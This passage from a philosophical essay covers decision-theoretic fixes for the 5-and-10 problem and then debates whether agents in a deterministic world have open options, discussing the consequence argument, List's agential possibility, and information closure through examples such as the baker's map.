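One repair is to have the agent first look for a proof that it will not take some action, and take that action if it finds one. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the same idea as a willingness to defy a proof of what one will do. The world's program already implies that taking $10 pays $10, so a proof that taking $10 pays $0 would also yield a proof that the agent will not take $10. The agent would then take $10, making the conclusion of that second proof false. A reliable proof system never proves anything false, so it cannot contain a proof that taking $10 pays $0.

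Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses an agent that avoids the problem without an explicit rule of defiance. The agent looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, and if it finds none, it tries the next best. Here it first looks for a way to get $10. It could prove that taking $5 pays $10 only if it could prove that it will not take $5, but a proof that taking $5 pays $10 would lead it to take $5. So it finds the ordinary proof that taking $10 pays $10, and takes the $10. This agent relies on a conditional about the action it takes, unlike the agent that took $5, which relied on a conditional about the action it rejected.

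The method works only when outcomes are provable, and it requires the ability to tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer always has. It can also go wrong when an agent uses it to judge another agent. Suppose a program always picks Low, which gets it 1, when it could have picked Medium for 2 or High for 3. An observer can prove that the program never picks Medium, which lets them prove that "if it picks Medium, it gets 3". The observer may then conclude that Medium was the program's best option. So a method that lets an agent choose well may be no use for working out what another agent should have done, which is what we usually want to know when we blame someone.

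A simpler repair is to keep the agent's program out of its reasoning. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* includes such a proposal, along with the objection that it restores a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. Causal decision theory similarly cuts the links between an action and its causes, and then works out the action's consequences. This is enough to make the agent take the $10.

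The barrier matters when the world contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent, and thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p, expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects, and so does its copy, so each gets 1. Many decision theorists consider defecting rational even here, so they would not count this result against the repair. Soares and Fallenstein do count it against the repair, because the two programs cannot choose differently.

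Exploration replaces some of the reasoning with experience. An agent that occasionally takes each action at random, without being able to predict when, can learn that taking $10 pays $10. For agents that reason with probabilities, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents this as the counterpart of defying proofs. Uncertainty alone is not enough. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it expects turning right to go badly and always turns left. Exploration can also mislead an agent, because a random action may have different consequences from a regular one. For example, an employer who can read a security guard's program might overlook a single random theft but would not hire a guard whose policy was to steal.

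In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor suggests abandoning the impossible supposition. One of her alternatives is that there is no fact about what would have happened, only conditionals that the agent can use while it is uncertain of its choice. This leaves the 5-and-10 problem unsolved, because an agent that becomes sure of its action too early can still mislead itself. Taylor prefers the other alternative, which is that if the agent had acted differently, it would have had a different program. Turning right is then logically possible, because the agent imagines a world in which someone wrote different code.

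Demski objected that such a world might differ from ours in many other ways. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that turning left earns a reward of 10 and turning right earns 5. A world in which its program still turns right after this experience might be so unusual that turning right there earns 100. The agent might then turn right in the actual world because of a reward that exists only in the imagined one. Taylor acknowledged that such worlds could be problematically strange, but thought it even stranger to imagine the same program producing a different result.

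People take the $10 without any of these repairs, and Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making does something we do not yet understand. McCarthy's account suggests part of an explanation. The results an agent compares are approximate situations, not complete states of the world. The tea drinker's picture of her kitchen leaves out nearly everything about her neurons, so "I have coffee" does not contradict anything in it. It would do so only if the picture included enough about her to derive that she will have tea. This explains how she can reason about coffee without absurdity, but it takes a further argument to show that coffee was really possible, as List's notion of agential possibility implies.

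## Can an agent have open options if physics fixes the future?

The tea drinker can imagine having coffee without contradicting herself, but van Inwagen's consequence argument implies that, if determinism is true, she never had any choice about having tea. Anyone who thinks coffee was open to her in a deterministic world has to reject a step in that argument.

### The consequence argument

*No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley, 2025) sets out the version that philosophers discuss most. It uses an operator, N, where "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. For example, nobody has any choice about whether the dinosaurs died out. Two rules let us derive new N-statements. In these rules, □p means that p is logically necessary, and p → q means "if p, then q".

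Rule Alpha: from □p, infer Np.

Rule Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is the rule that nobody has a choice about logical truths. Beta is the rule that if nobody has a choice about certain causes or reasons, nobody has a choice about what follows from them. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether a storm arrives, and nobody has a choice about whether flights stop if it does, then nobody has a choice about the flights stopping.

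Let P describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were people. Let L be the laws of nature, and let Q be the statement that the tea drinker has tea. The argument runs:

1. □((P and L) → Q), by the definition of determinism.
2. □(P → (L → Q)), which is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(P → (L → Q)), from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NP, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → Q), from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
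6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NQ, from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

Any other action could take the place of Q. If the argument is sound, determinism therefore leaves nobody a choice about anything they do.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta that involves a coin nobody tosses, although someone could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, since tossing it would not have let anyone make it land heads. The same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody has a choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails, but someone could have prevented that by tossing it. Van Inwagen revised the argument in response, and most of the later debate concerns lines 4 and 6.

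### Letting the past or the laws vary

Multiple-pasts compatibilists reject line 4. They accept that the past would have been different if the tea drinker had chosen coffee, but deny that this deprived her of the option. Local-miracle compatibilists, such as David Lewis, reject line 6. They hold that if she had chosen coffee, events would have departed from our actual laws shortly beforehand. Neither group says she had the power to change the past or break a law, only that the past or the laws would have been different.

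Both positions are consistent, but as Cyr and Gilley point out, they give up the idea, obvious to most people, that what has already happened limits our options. Someone who arrives after the last train has left cannot claim that she is still able to catch it on the grounds that she would have caught it if it had left later.

Barry Loewer, a philosopher of physics, argues that this intuition supports less than line 4 requires. The past that seems beyond our control is macroscopic, such as the departure of a train, whereas P describes the complete micro-state, which includes vastly more. Loewer uses an account of statistical mechanics that he developed with David Albert. It combines the dynamical laws with the assumption that the universe began in a particular macroscopic state of low entropy, and with a probability distribution over the micro-states that could have realised that state. An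 enormous number of microscopic histories fit everything macroscopic that happened up to the moment of choice. In some of them the agent goes on to choose tea, and in others coffee.

If the tea drinker had chosen coffee, then on this account the macroscopic past would probably have been the same and the microscopic past slightly different, all the way back. In this sense, the microscopic past depends on her decision. She cannot exploit this dependence because she has no way to tell which microscopic past goes with which drink. An incompatibilist can object that dependence is not control. If a barometer had shown a different reading, the air pressure would have been different, but the barometer does not control the pressure.

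Jennan Ismael reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of physical laws. According to *Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024), Ismael thinks the consequence argument gets much of its force from our everyday experience of pushes and pulls, which we wrongly read into microphysics. Determinism is a logical relation between complete states of the world. *Degrees of freedom* (Thyssen and Wenmackers, 2020) defines a world as deterministic if every world with the same laws that matches it completely at one time matches it at all times. On this definition, determinism has no direction, so the complete state of the world tonight would imply the state shortly after the Big Bang, just as that early state would imply tonight's. Macroscopic facts about the past leave many micro-states open and do not imply which drink she will choose.

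This symmetry weakens the support for line 4, though it does not give anyone control over the past. Our evidence that the past is beyond our control, such as memories, records and failed attempts to undo things, is all about macroscopic events. It leaves open whether microscopic detail that no record preserves is also beyond our control.

Thyssen and Wenmackers build on related ideas from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. They picture a space with one point for every micro-state. Under deterministic laws, each point belongs to exactly one complete history of the world, so a small region corresponds to a bundle of histories. The laws do not select one history from the bundle, but Thyssen and Wenmackers suggest that agents' choices throughout time could help select one. They draw on List to explain how an agent could do this.

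### List's agential possibility

Determinism implies that only one future sequence of events is physically possible. To conclude that only one action is possible for the agent, we must also assume that whenever physics allows only one future, the agent has only one course of action. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) calls this the linking assumption and thinks it is false.

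His argument uses a coarse-graining, σ, from micro-states to agent-level states. A physical history specifies the micro-state at every time, and applying σ throughout turns it into an agent-level history. Determinism means that two physical histories that match up to any time t match forever. List then defines possibility in the same way at both levels:

An agent-level history is accessible at time t if it matches the actual agent-level history up to t.

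An action is agentially possible at t if the agent performs it in at least one accessible history.

List illustrates the idea with two diagrams. In the physical diagram, each row is a moment, each dot is a micro-state, and lines run upwards from dot to dot without branching. A grid divides the dots into boxes, one for each agent-level state. The agent-level diagram replaces each box with a single large dot. Two separate physical lines that pass through the same box and then enter different boxes now look like one path that forks, because the agent-level description does not distinguish them while they share a box.

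Coarse descriptions are easy to invent, so List has to explain why this one determines what people can do. Part of his answer is that science supports treating agents as real. Decision theory gives each agent a set of options, and adding or removing an option can change what the theory predicts even if the agent would never take it. List argues in *Mechanical Choices* (2023) that we cannot explain why someone turns up for an appointment without assuming that she could have stayed away.

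List also appeals to ordinary language. The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed that "can" always means "can, in view of" something that the context supplies. A traveller can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of her bank balance. List thinks that a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted differently means in view of the murderer's capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle, since the answer would then be trivial.

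List accepts that there would be no agential alternatives if psychology were deterministic, so that an agent's beliefs, desires and circumstances always allowed only one action. By this standard, a greedy fork machine could not have turned right, because its values are part of its agent-level state and determine which way it turns. A softmax machine could have turned right if its seed counts as microscopic detail, but not if the seed is part of its agent-level state.

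List therefore argues that the consequence argument makes a category mistake by combining P and L, which belong to physics, with Q and N, which belong to the level of agents. He doubts that combinations such as NP are well formed. *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* (Birch, 2020) describes the two versions that List thinks remain. A purely physical version would contain no conclusion about agents. A purely agent-level version would need psychological facts and laws that imply each action, and nobody has found such laws.

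### Two deterministic worlds

Very simple worlds show what agential possibility requires. Suppose a machine has eight micro-states. It is at a fork in states 1 to 4, has gone left in states 5 to 7, and has gone right in state 8. The only law swaps 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8 at every step. This law is deterministic, and it is reversible because applying it again restores the previous state.

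| Starting micro-state | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Left | Fork | Left |
| 4 | Right | Fork | Right |

If the machine starts at the fork, both turns are agentially possible. Three of the four micro-states lead left and one leads right, so if they are equally likely, the odds of turning left are 3 to 1. But every later turn repeats the first. A machine that began in state 2 goes to 6, returns to 2, and goes to 6 again. Once it has turned left, only states 1, 2 and 3 fit its history, and all of them lead left.

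List's informal and formal accounts disagree about this example. Informally, List calls an action possible if it is consistent with the current agent-level state. The state "at the fork" is consistent with both turns on every visit. His formal definition requires the whole agent-level history up to that point to match, so it allows a choice only on the first visit. The two accounts agree if the agent-level state includes a memory of every earlier turn. The formal definition seems better, because an observer who had watched the machine for a while would not think it could still go either way.

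Multiple realisability is therefore not enough to keep options open. After the first left turn, three micro-states still realise "at the fork, having gone left", but they all lead to the same action. Any world with finitely many micro-states has this problem to some degree, because each open choice rules out some of the previously possible micro-states. Four starting states allow at most four histories, which can branch in at most three places.

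A world with infinitely many micro-states can avoid the problem. The baker's map, which takes its name from the kneading of dough, is a standard example. Its micro-state is a point in a square with sides of length 1, at a distance x from the left edge and y from the bottom. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left:

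If x < ½: x′ = 2x and y′ = y/2

If x ≥ ½: x′ = 2x − 1 and y′ = (y + 1)/2

Suppose the agent-level description includes only which half of the square the point is in, with the left half meaning "turn left" and the right half "turn right". The first binary digit of x determines the half. Each step moves that digit to the front of y, and the next digit of x takes its place. No digits are lost, so the map is reversible.

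Starting from x = 0.3, the point moves to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The turns are left, right, left, left, right, right, left, left. If the point starts from x = 0.301, it makes the same first seven turns but goes right on the eighth. At the agent level, the two histories are identical until that turn, though each was completely determined from the beginning.

If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, each turn has a 50% chance of going left, whatever the previous turns were. Ten observed turns confine the starting value of x to a strip 1/1024 wide, but half of that strip leads left next and half leads right. The observer can never predict the next turn from the previous ones, because x has infinitely many digits. Someone who knew the digits could predict every turn, so the agent level lacks information closure.

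The baker's map supports List's claim that chance can emerge from deterministic physics, as it does in statistical mechanics. It does not show that choice can emerge too, because nothing in the square compares left with right.

Thyssen and Wenmackers think even this kind of openness would not satisfy some libertarians. A coin has two possible outcomes, but its long-run frequencies are fixed, and they treat this as a "statistical determinism" that also limits freedom. They propose a stronger requirement, that the agent could have acted otherwise unconstrained by probabilities. This seems too demanding. If someone chooses tea nine times in ten because she prefers it, the stable frequency reflects her preference and does not obviously limit her freedom.

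### Fixing the micro-state

Many of List's critics accept his diagrams but argue that the agent-level branches disappear once we consider which micro-state is actual. Gebharter (2020) illustrates this with a probabilistic model in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*. A system has three possible micro-states, 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and it stays in whichever one it starts in. Micro-states 1 and 2 realise the same agent-level state at the first two moments but different ones at the third. An agent in the shared state has a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of ending up in the state realised by micro-state 1 and 0.625 of ending up in the one realised by micro-state 2, so there seem to be two possible futures.

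But the system must actually be in one of the micro-states, so Gebharter gives that one a probability of 1 and the others 0. Only one agent-level history then remains possible, whichever micro-state it is. Gebharter concludes that the earlier probabilities represented ignorance about which micro-state the system was in. They might explain why an agent feels free, but List set out to show that agents really have alternatives.

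Determinism alone does not justify the last step, because it means only that each micro-state has a single successor and leaves open which micro-state is actual. Giving one micro-state a probability of 1 amounts to holding the microscopic past fixed, as line 4 of the consequence argument does. List thinks we should not hold it fixed when we ask what an agent can do. Gebharter's model shows how much depends on this view, but it does not show that the view is wrong.

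List answers the charge of mere ignorance by arguing that determinism is relative to a level of description. The atmosphere may be deterministic as a collection of molecules but indeterministic as a weather system, in which higher temperatures only raise the probability of a thunderstorm. He considers it arbitrary to let the lower level settle the matter, since we regard ecosystems and institutions as no less real than electrons. This is a good defence of the reality of macroscopic chance, but it leaves open whether such chance is what people mean when they wonder if someone could have acted differently.

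In *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, Menges (2021) argues that at least one everyday sense of "can do otherwise" conflicts with physical determinism. In Menges's example, Afia wants a drink of water. Two micro-states could realise her desire, one that leads her to get up and one that leads her to stay seated. She gets up, and we later learn which micro-state she was in. Menges thinks it would be natural to say that, contrary to what Afia believed, there was nothing she could have done to stay seated. List could accept that this sense of "can do otherwise" conflicts with determinism while denying that it matters for free will.

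Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, tries to show that microscopic facts affect ordinary claims about what is possible. Wright imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a narrow slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surround. The macroscopic set-up is the same each time, but tiny differences send some atoms through and not others. By List's standard, when the red light comes on, the green light could have come on instead. But once a detector has measured the atom's velocity and we know that it will pass through, Wright finds it very hard to maintain that the green light could still come on.

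Wright draws the same lesson for people. Suppose you wonder on Friday whether to visit Manchester, then spend Saturday in London. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body could not have been in Manchester that day, so your body could not have been there, and so neither could you. The controversial step is from atoms to body, and the slit is supposed to support that step.

List can partly answer the slit case. A detector reading is a macroscopic fact, so once the detector shows it, the macroscopic state no longer allows a green light, and List can agree that green is now impossible. Similarly, if a gauge showed the second digit of x in the baker's map, the observer-level state would determine the next turn.

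But suppose a perfect detector in a locked room prints out what the tea drinker will choose, and nobody reads it. List defines an agent-level state to include the agent's macroscopic environment. If the printout is part of that environment, it removes her option of coffee, even though she would be no different without it. List could exclude the printout because no theory of her behaviour would include it. That seems reasonable, but then whether she has an option depends on which macroscopic facts a psychologist would find useful.

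### Is there a category mistake?

Birch reconstructs the consequence argument inside List's framework to show that it can move from the physical level to the agential level without confusing the two. He first objects that List's definition of agential accessibility assumes that compatibilism is true. The definition requires accessible histories to share only the agent-level past, while an incompatibilist thinks they must also share the physical past. In Birch's view, the framework represents compatibilism precisely but is not an argument for it.

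Birch therefore leaves agential accessibility undefined at first and expands the framework. A "world" is now a pair, made up of a physical history and an agent-level history. A new statement, Ψ, expresses the supervenience of one on the other. Birch thinks List cannot object to statements that mix levels in this way, because List needs one to express supervenience. A bridging principle then connects the levels:

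A world is agentially accessible if and only if its agent-level history is agentially accessible and its physical history is physically accessible.

Birch replaces van Inwagen's informal N with a precise one, on which Np means that p is true in every agentially accessible world. Beta is then valid, because if p and p → q are both true in every accessible world, so is q. The untossed coin is no longer a counterexample. If tossing it is possible and it might then land heads, it lands heads in some accessible world, so N does not apply to "the coin does not land heads".

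The new argument starts from a consequence of determinism and supervenience, that P, L and Ψ together imply Q. It adds the premises that nobody can act so that the physical past (NP), the laws (NL) or the link between levels (NΨ) would be different. Applying Beta three times gives NQ, that having tea was agentially necessary.

The reconstruction seems to defeat the accusation of a category mistake. In its support, Cyr and Gilley point out that we can sensibly ask whether anyone has a choice about there being an electron in a particle collider. Someone might well have that choice, if pressing a button would put the electron there. They add that we could state the whole argument in terms of particles and apply supervenience at the end. If nobody has a choice about where the particles in the tea drinker's arm go, nobody has a choice about which tin she picks up.

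A compatibilist can still reject Birch's bridging principle, as Birch acknowledges. The principle allows only worlds with the same microscopic past, which guarantees the premise List would most want to deny. Birch expects List to call it a dramatic redefinition of the agential "can". He answers that we already apply "can" to microscopic events, as in "I cannot stop a virus mutating". This shows that such statements are meaningful, but not that every microscopic fact about the past limits what a person can do.

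### What should we hold fixed?

Without the accusation of a category mistake, List's position looks more like a traditional one, and Sekatskaya and Gebharter argue in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* that it is a form of classical compatibilism. They imagine someone deciding between tea and coffee, whose state of mind could have any of three physical realisations. One leads to tea and another to coffee. In the third, perhaps because of a neurological disorder that moves her hand, she takes vodka, which she was not considering. By List's definition, all three outcomes are accessible. But she can have coffee only if one of the micro-states that realise coffee occurs, and given the actual microscopic past, none of them can. If we hold that past fixed, List's view is inconsistent.

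Their proposed solution is to replace the usual principle with "Supervenient Fixity", which holds fixed the laws and the agent-level past but lets the microscopic past vary. Coffee is then possible because the tea drinker would have chosen it if the same beliefs, desires and deliberation had been realised differently. This means rejecting line 4 of the consequence argument, much as Loewer does.

The revised view still offers more than most versions of classical compatibilism. Those usually let the agent's desires differ in the imagined alternative, so she has coffee because she wanted it more. Sekatskaya and Gebharter keep her psychology the same until the moment of choice. They think this is as close as a deterministic world can come to what libertarians want.

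This view also faces the libertarian's problem with luck. If a person's psychology up to the moment of choice is compatible with her having either of two drinks, microscopic detail that she knows nothing about must settle which one she has. Alfred Mele raised this objection against List. List had answered a version of it with the example of Martin Luther, who said he could do no other when he refused to retract his criticism of the Church. According to List, Luther could have retracted, but his refusal was not a fluke, because only refusing fitted his convictions. This explains why the refusal made sense for Luther. But if he could also have retracted, microscopic detail still settled whether he acted on his convictions.

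Sekatskaya and Gebharter respond by distinguishing kinds of control. The tea drinker has rational control over choosing tea or coffee, because her reasons support either, but not over choosing vodka. They say she also has causal control, because the detail that settles the outcome lies in how her own state of mind is realised, not in something outside her. Calling this control is generous, because she cannot influence how her states are realised. Sekatskaya and Gebharter accept that limitation but point out that it applies to everyone on any theory of free will.

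Cyr and Gilley agree that List tacitly gives up either the fixed past or the fixed laws, and they object that he gives no reason for doing so. They compare his agent to someone playing a video game whose code is deterministic. The current screen could have come from two different states of the code, one leading to victory and the other to defeat. A player who discovered that the game was in the second state would be right to think she had no real alternative to defeat. The comparison is imperfect because the code is outside the player and frustrates her efforts, whereas the tea drinker's micro-state includes her own deliberation and none of her efforts fail.

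List's criticism of other compatibilists makes the complaint harder to dismiss. In *Mechanical Choices*, he objects to the conditional analysis because the nearest worlds in which the agent chooses differently may differ from ours as far back as the Big Bang, and so may never have been accessible from ours. The same is true of the physical histories that realise his own agential alternatives. He can reply that his alternatives share the agent's entire psychological past, while those in the conditional analysis need not. But this is an advantage only if the psychological past matters to what the agent can do and the microscopic past does not.

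The two sides therefore disagree about which facts about the past limit an agent's options. Both accept that the complete micro-state allows only one future and that the agent-level history may allow several. More physics would not settle which of the two matters. Kratzer's account of "can" does not settle it either, because it makes the answer depend on context, and the two sides disagree about which context is appropriate for judging responsibility.

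The success of decision theory gives List some support, but Wright points out that a theory can explain a practice without justifying it. An anthropologist can explain a ritual by describing the participants' beliefs about their gods, even if no gods exist. Similarly, psychologists may need to describe people as having options in order to predict what they do, even if people lack the kind of options that would make blame fair. In correspondence with Wright, List replied that responsibility is an agent-level notion, so we should assess its requirements at that level. But a notion can belong to one level and still have requirements at another. For example, whether a piece of paper is a banknote is a social matter, but it depends partly on who physically printed it.

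Menges suggests that defenders of List's approach should look to moral reasoning for the missing support. They would need to show that a person's reasons, abilities and circumstances count when we decide whether it is fair to blame her, but the microscopic details that realise them do not.

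## Can the agent level be described without its physics?

List gives the agent-level past a special role in determining what a person can do. His view would be easier to defend if the agent level were independent of the physics beneath it, so that psychologists could ignore micro-states without losing anything. Many discussions of this independence focus on whether the agent level is "reducible", a word people use for three different claims.

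### Three senses of "reducible"

The weakest claim is that agents consist of nothing but physical parts. Reductionists and emergentists generally agree on this today, but Butterfield (2012) points out in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* that belief in "vital forces" was sensible before the rise of biochemistry and molecular biology.

A stronger claim is that we could in principle derive the truths about agents from physics. Butterfield defines reduction as adding a definition of each higher-level term to the lower-level theory, then deducing the higher-level laws. Reductionists and weak emergentists accept that such a derivation is possible in principle, but strong emergentists deny it.

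Many philosophers have thought multiple realisability rules out such a derivation. Jerry Fodor's example was money, which can be metal, paper or an electronic record. A physical definition of money would be a very long list joined by "or", and Fodor doubted that anything with such a definition could appear in a physical law. Elliott Sober replied that a long list does not prevent us from deducing a higher-level law, or the deduction from explaining that law. Butterfield agrees, but concedes that a definition a million pages long would be useless to scientists. So List may be right that psychological concepts do not translate into physical ones in practice, but this does not show that they cannot be derived in principle.

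The third claim is that physical explanations could replace psychological ones. Emergentists reject it, and reductionists disagree among themselves. Radical materialists expect neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs, whereas Butterfield accepts derivability but still thinks that higher levels have their own laws and explanations. Hilary Putnam's example of a higher-level explanation was a square peg that fits a square hole but not a round one. The shapes explain this whether the peg is wood or steel, and describing every particle would add vast detail that makes no difference. Bhogal argues in *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance* that anyone who values higher-level explanations for this reason should also accept a kind of objective chance in deterministic worlds, which List's account needs.

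Accepting or rejecting any of these claims doesn't settle whether the agent level is independent. A level might be derivable from physics and still follow laws that can be stated without physical detail. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) describes the sciences as "semi-autonomous" and counts a level as well defined if it has closure, a precisely defined property.

### When a level stands alone

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare an independent level to software. When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the spins of the electrons in its transistors. To make this exact, imagine two observers who are trying to predict what an agent will do. One knows the complete history of agent-level states, Z, and the other knows the complete history of micro-states, X. The agent level has information closure if both observers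 can predict its future equally well:

I(X past; Z future) = I(Z past; Z future)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

A system with three micro-states is enough to show what closure requires. Micro-states 1 and 2 both realise "undecided", and micro-state 3 realises "act". After acting, the system always becomes undecided. Whenever the next state is "undecided", it is equally likely to be micro-state 1 or 2.

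Suppose that micro-states 1 and 2 each lead to "act" with probability 0.3. Both observers then make the same prediction, so the level is closed. If the probability for micro-state 2 rises to 0.6, the level is no longer closed. The observer who sees only the agent level predicts action with probability 0.45, however long she has watched, while the one who sees the micro-state predicts 0.3 or 0.6. Seeing the micro-state provides about 0.07 bits of extra information at each undecided step.

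Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by sorting histories into groups. Two micro-level histories belong in the same group if they give the same predictions about the agent-level future, and agent-level histories are sorted in the same way. The level has causal closure if the two sets of groups match one to one. In the first version of the chain, each sorting gives two groups. In the second, the micro-level sorting gives three because it must separate 1 from 2. Rosas and colleagues prove that information closure and causal closure always occur together. But the word "causal" is only fully justified if X includes everything relevant, since otherwise the groups may reflect correlations with something outside the description.

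At any level, the groups of histories and the probabilities of moving between them form the simplest machine that can predict that level. A level has computational closure if we can build its machine by merging states of the micro-level machine. For levels that depend only on the current micro-state, as these do, computational closure is a weaker condition than information closure. Rosas and colleagues prove that information closure implies computational closure for such levels, and the second version of the chain shows that the reverse is false. Merging 1 and 2 gives a machine that acts from "undecided" with probability 0.45. This is the agent-level machine, even though the level lacks information closure.

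A third version has neither kind of closure. Suppose the system stays in the same micro-state for as long as it is undecided, and 1 and 2 still have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Continued indecision is then evidence that the system is in micro-state 1. The agent-level observer's prediction falls from 0.45 to 0.41 after one undecided step, then to 0.37, and approaches 0.3 as the indecision continues. Her machine needs a different state for every length of indecision, so it can't be produced by merging three states.

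These differences match an older distinction in the theory of Markov chains. A chain is strongly lumpable if merging its states gives another Markov chain with the same transition probabilities whatever the starting distribution. It is weakly lumpable if the merged chain is Markov for at least one starting distribution. The first version is strongly lumpable, but the second is only weakly lumpable, because a group of systems that all started in micro-state 2 would at first act 60% of the time. Under some technical conditions, strong lumpability guarantees information closure, but weak lumpability does not.

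### Hardware and seeds

The fork machine passes the closure test for hardware. Its policy of going left with probability 0.88 depends on two stored values and a temperature setting, and any chip that runs the program correctly produces the same policy. If a chip overheated and corrupted the stored values, closure would fail, because an observer would then need to know about the chip.

The formula for the policy does not include the seed, so changing the seed leaves the probability at 0.88, but the seed fixes the actual turn. Someone who knows only the values has about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the turn, and also knowing the seed removes that uncertainty. If the machine learns from its rewards, the seed also affects its later policy by determining which rewards it gets.

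Including the seed in the agent-level state would restore closure, but it would also remove the machine's alternative by List's standard.

### Openness and closure conflict under determinism

The definitions imply that this trade-off applies to every agent in a deterministic world. Let H(A | B) be the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known, and let X include both the agent and its surroundings.

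1. Under determinism, the current micro-state fixes the next one. By supervenience, the next micro-state fixes the next agent-level state. Therefore H(next Z | X past) = 0.
2. Under information closure, the agent-level past predicts the next agent-level state as well as the micro-level past does. Therefore H(next Z | Z past) = H(next Z | X past).
3. From 1 and 2, H(next Z | Z past) = 0.

If physics is deterministic and the agent level is closed, the agent level is deterministic too. So if physics is deterministic but the agent-level past gives both tea and coffee some probability, micro-level detail would help predict the choice. The closure gap, meaning the predictive advantage of knowing the micro-state, then equals all the uncertainty that the agent-level past leaves open.

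The table compares uncertainty about the next step, in bits. The chain's figures apply when the system is undecided, and the fork machine's apply to a single turn.

| System | Given the agent-level past | Given the micro-state | Closure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Chain with 0.3 and 0.6, mixing | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.067 |
| Fork machine, seed left out | 0.529 | 0 | 0.529 |
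| Fork machine, seed included | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baker's map | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first chain is both open and closed, which is possible because its micro-level is random. In the deterministic systems, the closure gap equals the openness.

Butterfield makes a similar point without measuring information. He says two levels "mesh" if all the micro-states in an agent-level state lead to the same next agent-level state. If the levels do not mesh, a deterministic micro-level produces an indeterministic higher level, and he suggests that a compatibilist could take free will to involve this indeterminism. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) also states that coarse-graining does not generally preserve determinism. The derivation gives a condition under which it does.

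Closure is less demanding than meshing because it allows the agent-level observer to use the whole past. Rosas and colleagues describe four micro-states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, with the first two realising A and the last two realising B. An observer who knows only that the system is now in A cannot predict the next state, so the levels do not mesh. But an observer who also knows the previous state can predict every later one, so the level is closed. The fork machine could also be closed without meshing. If one of 1,000 possible seeds supplied the numbers for a long series of turns, an observer could usually identify the seed after a few dozen turns, and the machine would then have no open options left.

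The derivation allows options with probability zero. Such an option might still be possible in List's formal sense, since his definition requires only that some history leads to it. But if coffee were a real option only in this sense, nobody would ever expect the tea drinker to choose it.

### What an emergentist can answer

An emergentist can give up closure. List believes in choice because our best explanations of human behaviour require it, and explanations can be indispensable without being complete. Butterfield gives a respectable precedent from physics for levels that do not mesh. In pilot-wave theory, an interpretation of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions and everything evolves deterministically. If we leave out the positions and describe only the quantum state, its evolution becomes random, with the same probabilities as in standard quantum mechanics.

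An emergentist who gives this answer can no longer say that psychology needs nothing from physics. Butterfield agrees with David Papineau that Fodor made this mistake by assuming, without justification, that higher-level sciences would mesh with physics. Papineau thinks selection often makes them mesh, because evolution and learning favour mechanisms that produce a useful result, whatever those mechanisms are made of. For example, we would expect a thirsty animal to drink, no matter which pattern of neurons realises its thirst.

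If selection works like this on human choices, the agent level should come closest to closure when it matters most which option is chosen. Under determinism, those choices would also be the least open. The tea drinker might have real alternatives when she hardly cares which drink she has, but almost none when she has an excellent reason to avoid coffee. This does not refute List, but it makes the alternatives he describes less useful for defending responsibility, which mostly concerns choices that matter.

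Another answer requires something weaker than closure. In the second version of the chain, the agent level had a stable law, and no further agent-level evidence could improve on its prediction of 0.45. A deterministic world can have such laws. In the baker's map, for example, the chance of going left stays at 50% when the starting points are spread evenly over the square. This weaker condition is the counterpart of weak lumpability, and it is compatible with open options.

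Such laws depend on how the micro-states are distributed. If every system following the baker's map started at x = 0.3, they would all make the same turns, and the law would fail. Rosas and colleagues therefore describe information closure as more robust than computational closure, since departures from the steady-state distribution can disrupt computational closure.

The dependence may be mild, however. *Less is Different* (2011), also by Butterfield, discusses Henri Poincaré's explanation of why a roulette wheel has stable odds. A wheel might be more likely to stop late in its final turn, with the probability density rising in proportion to the angle. If the first half of the wheel is red and the second half is black, red wins only 25% of the time. If the wheel instead has 18 red and 18 black arcs, alternating and starting with red, red wins 48.6% of the time. As the number of arcs grows,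 the figure approaches 50% for almost any way of spinning the wheel. If brains resemble roulette wheels in this respect, the odds of a choice would hardly depend on how the micro-states were distributed, though physical detail would still fix each individual outcome.

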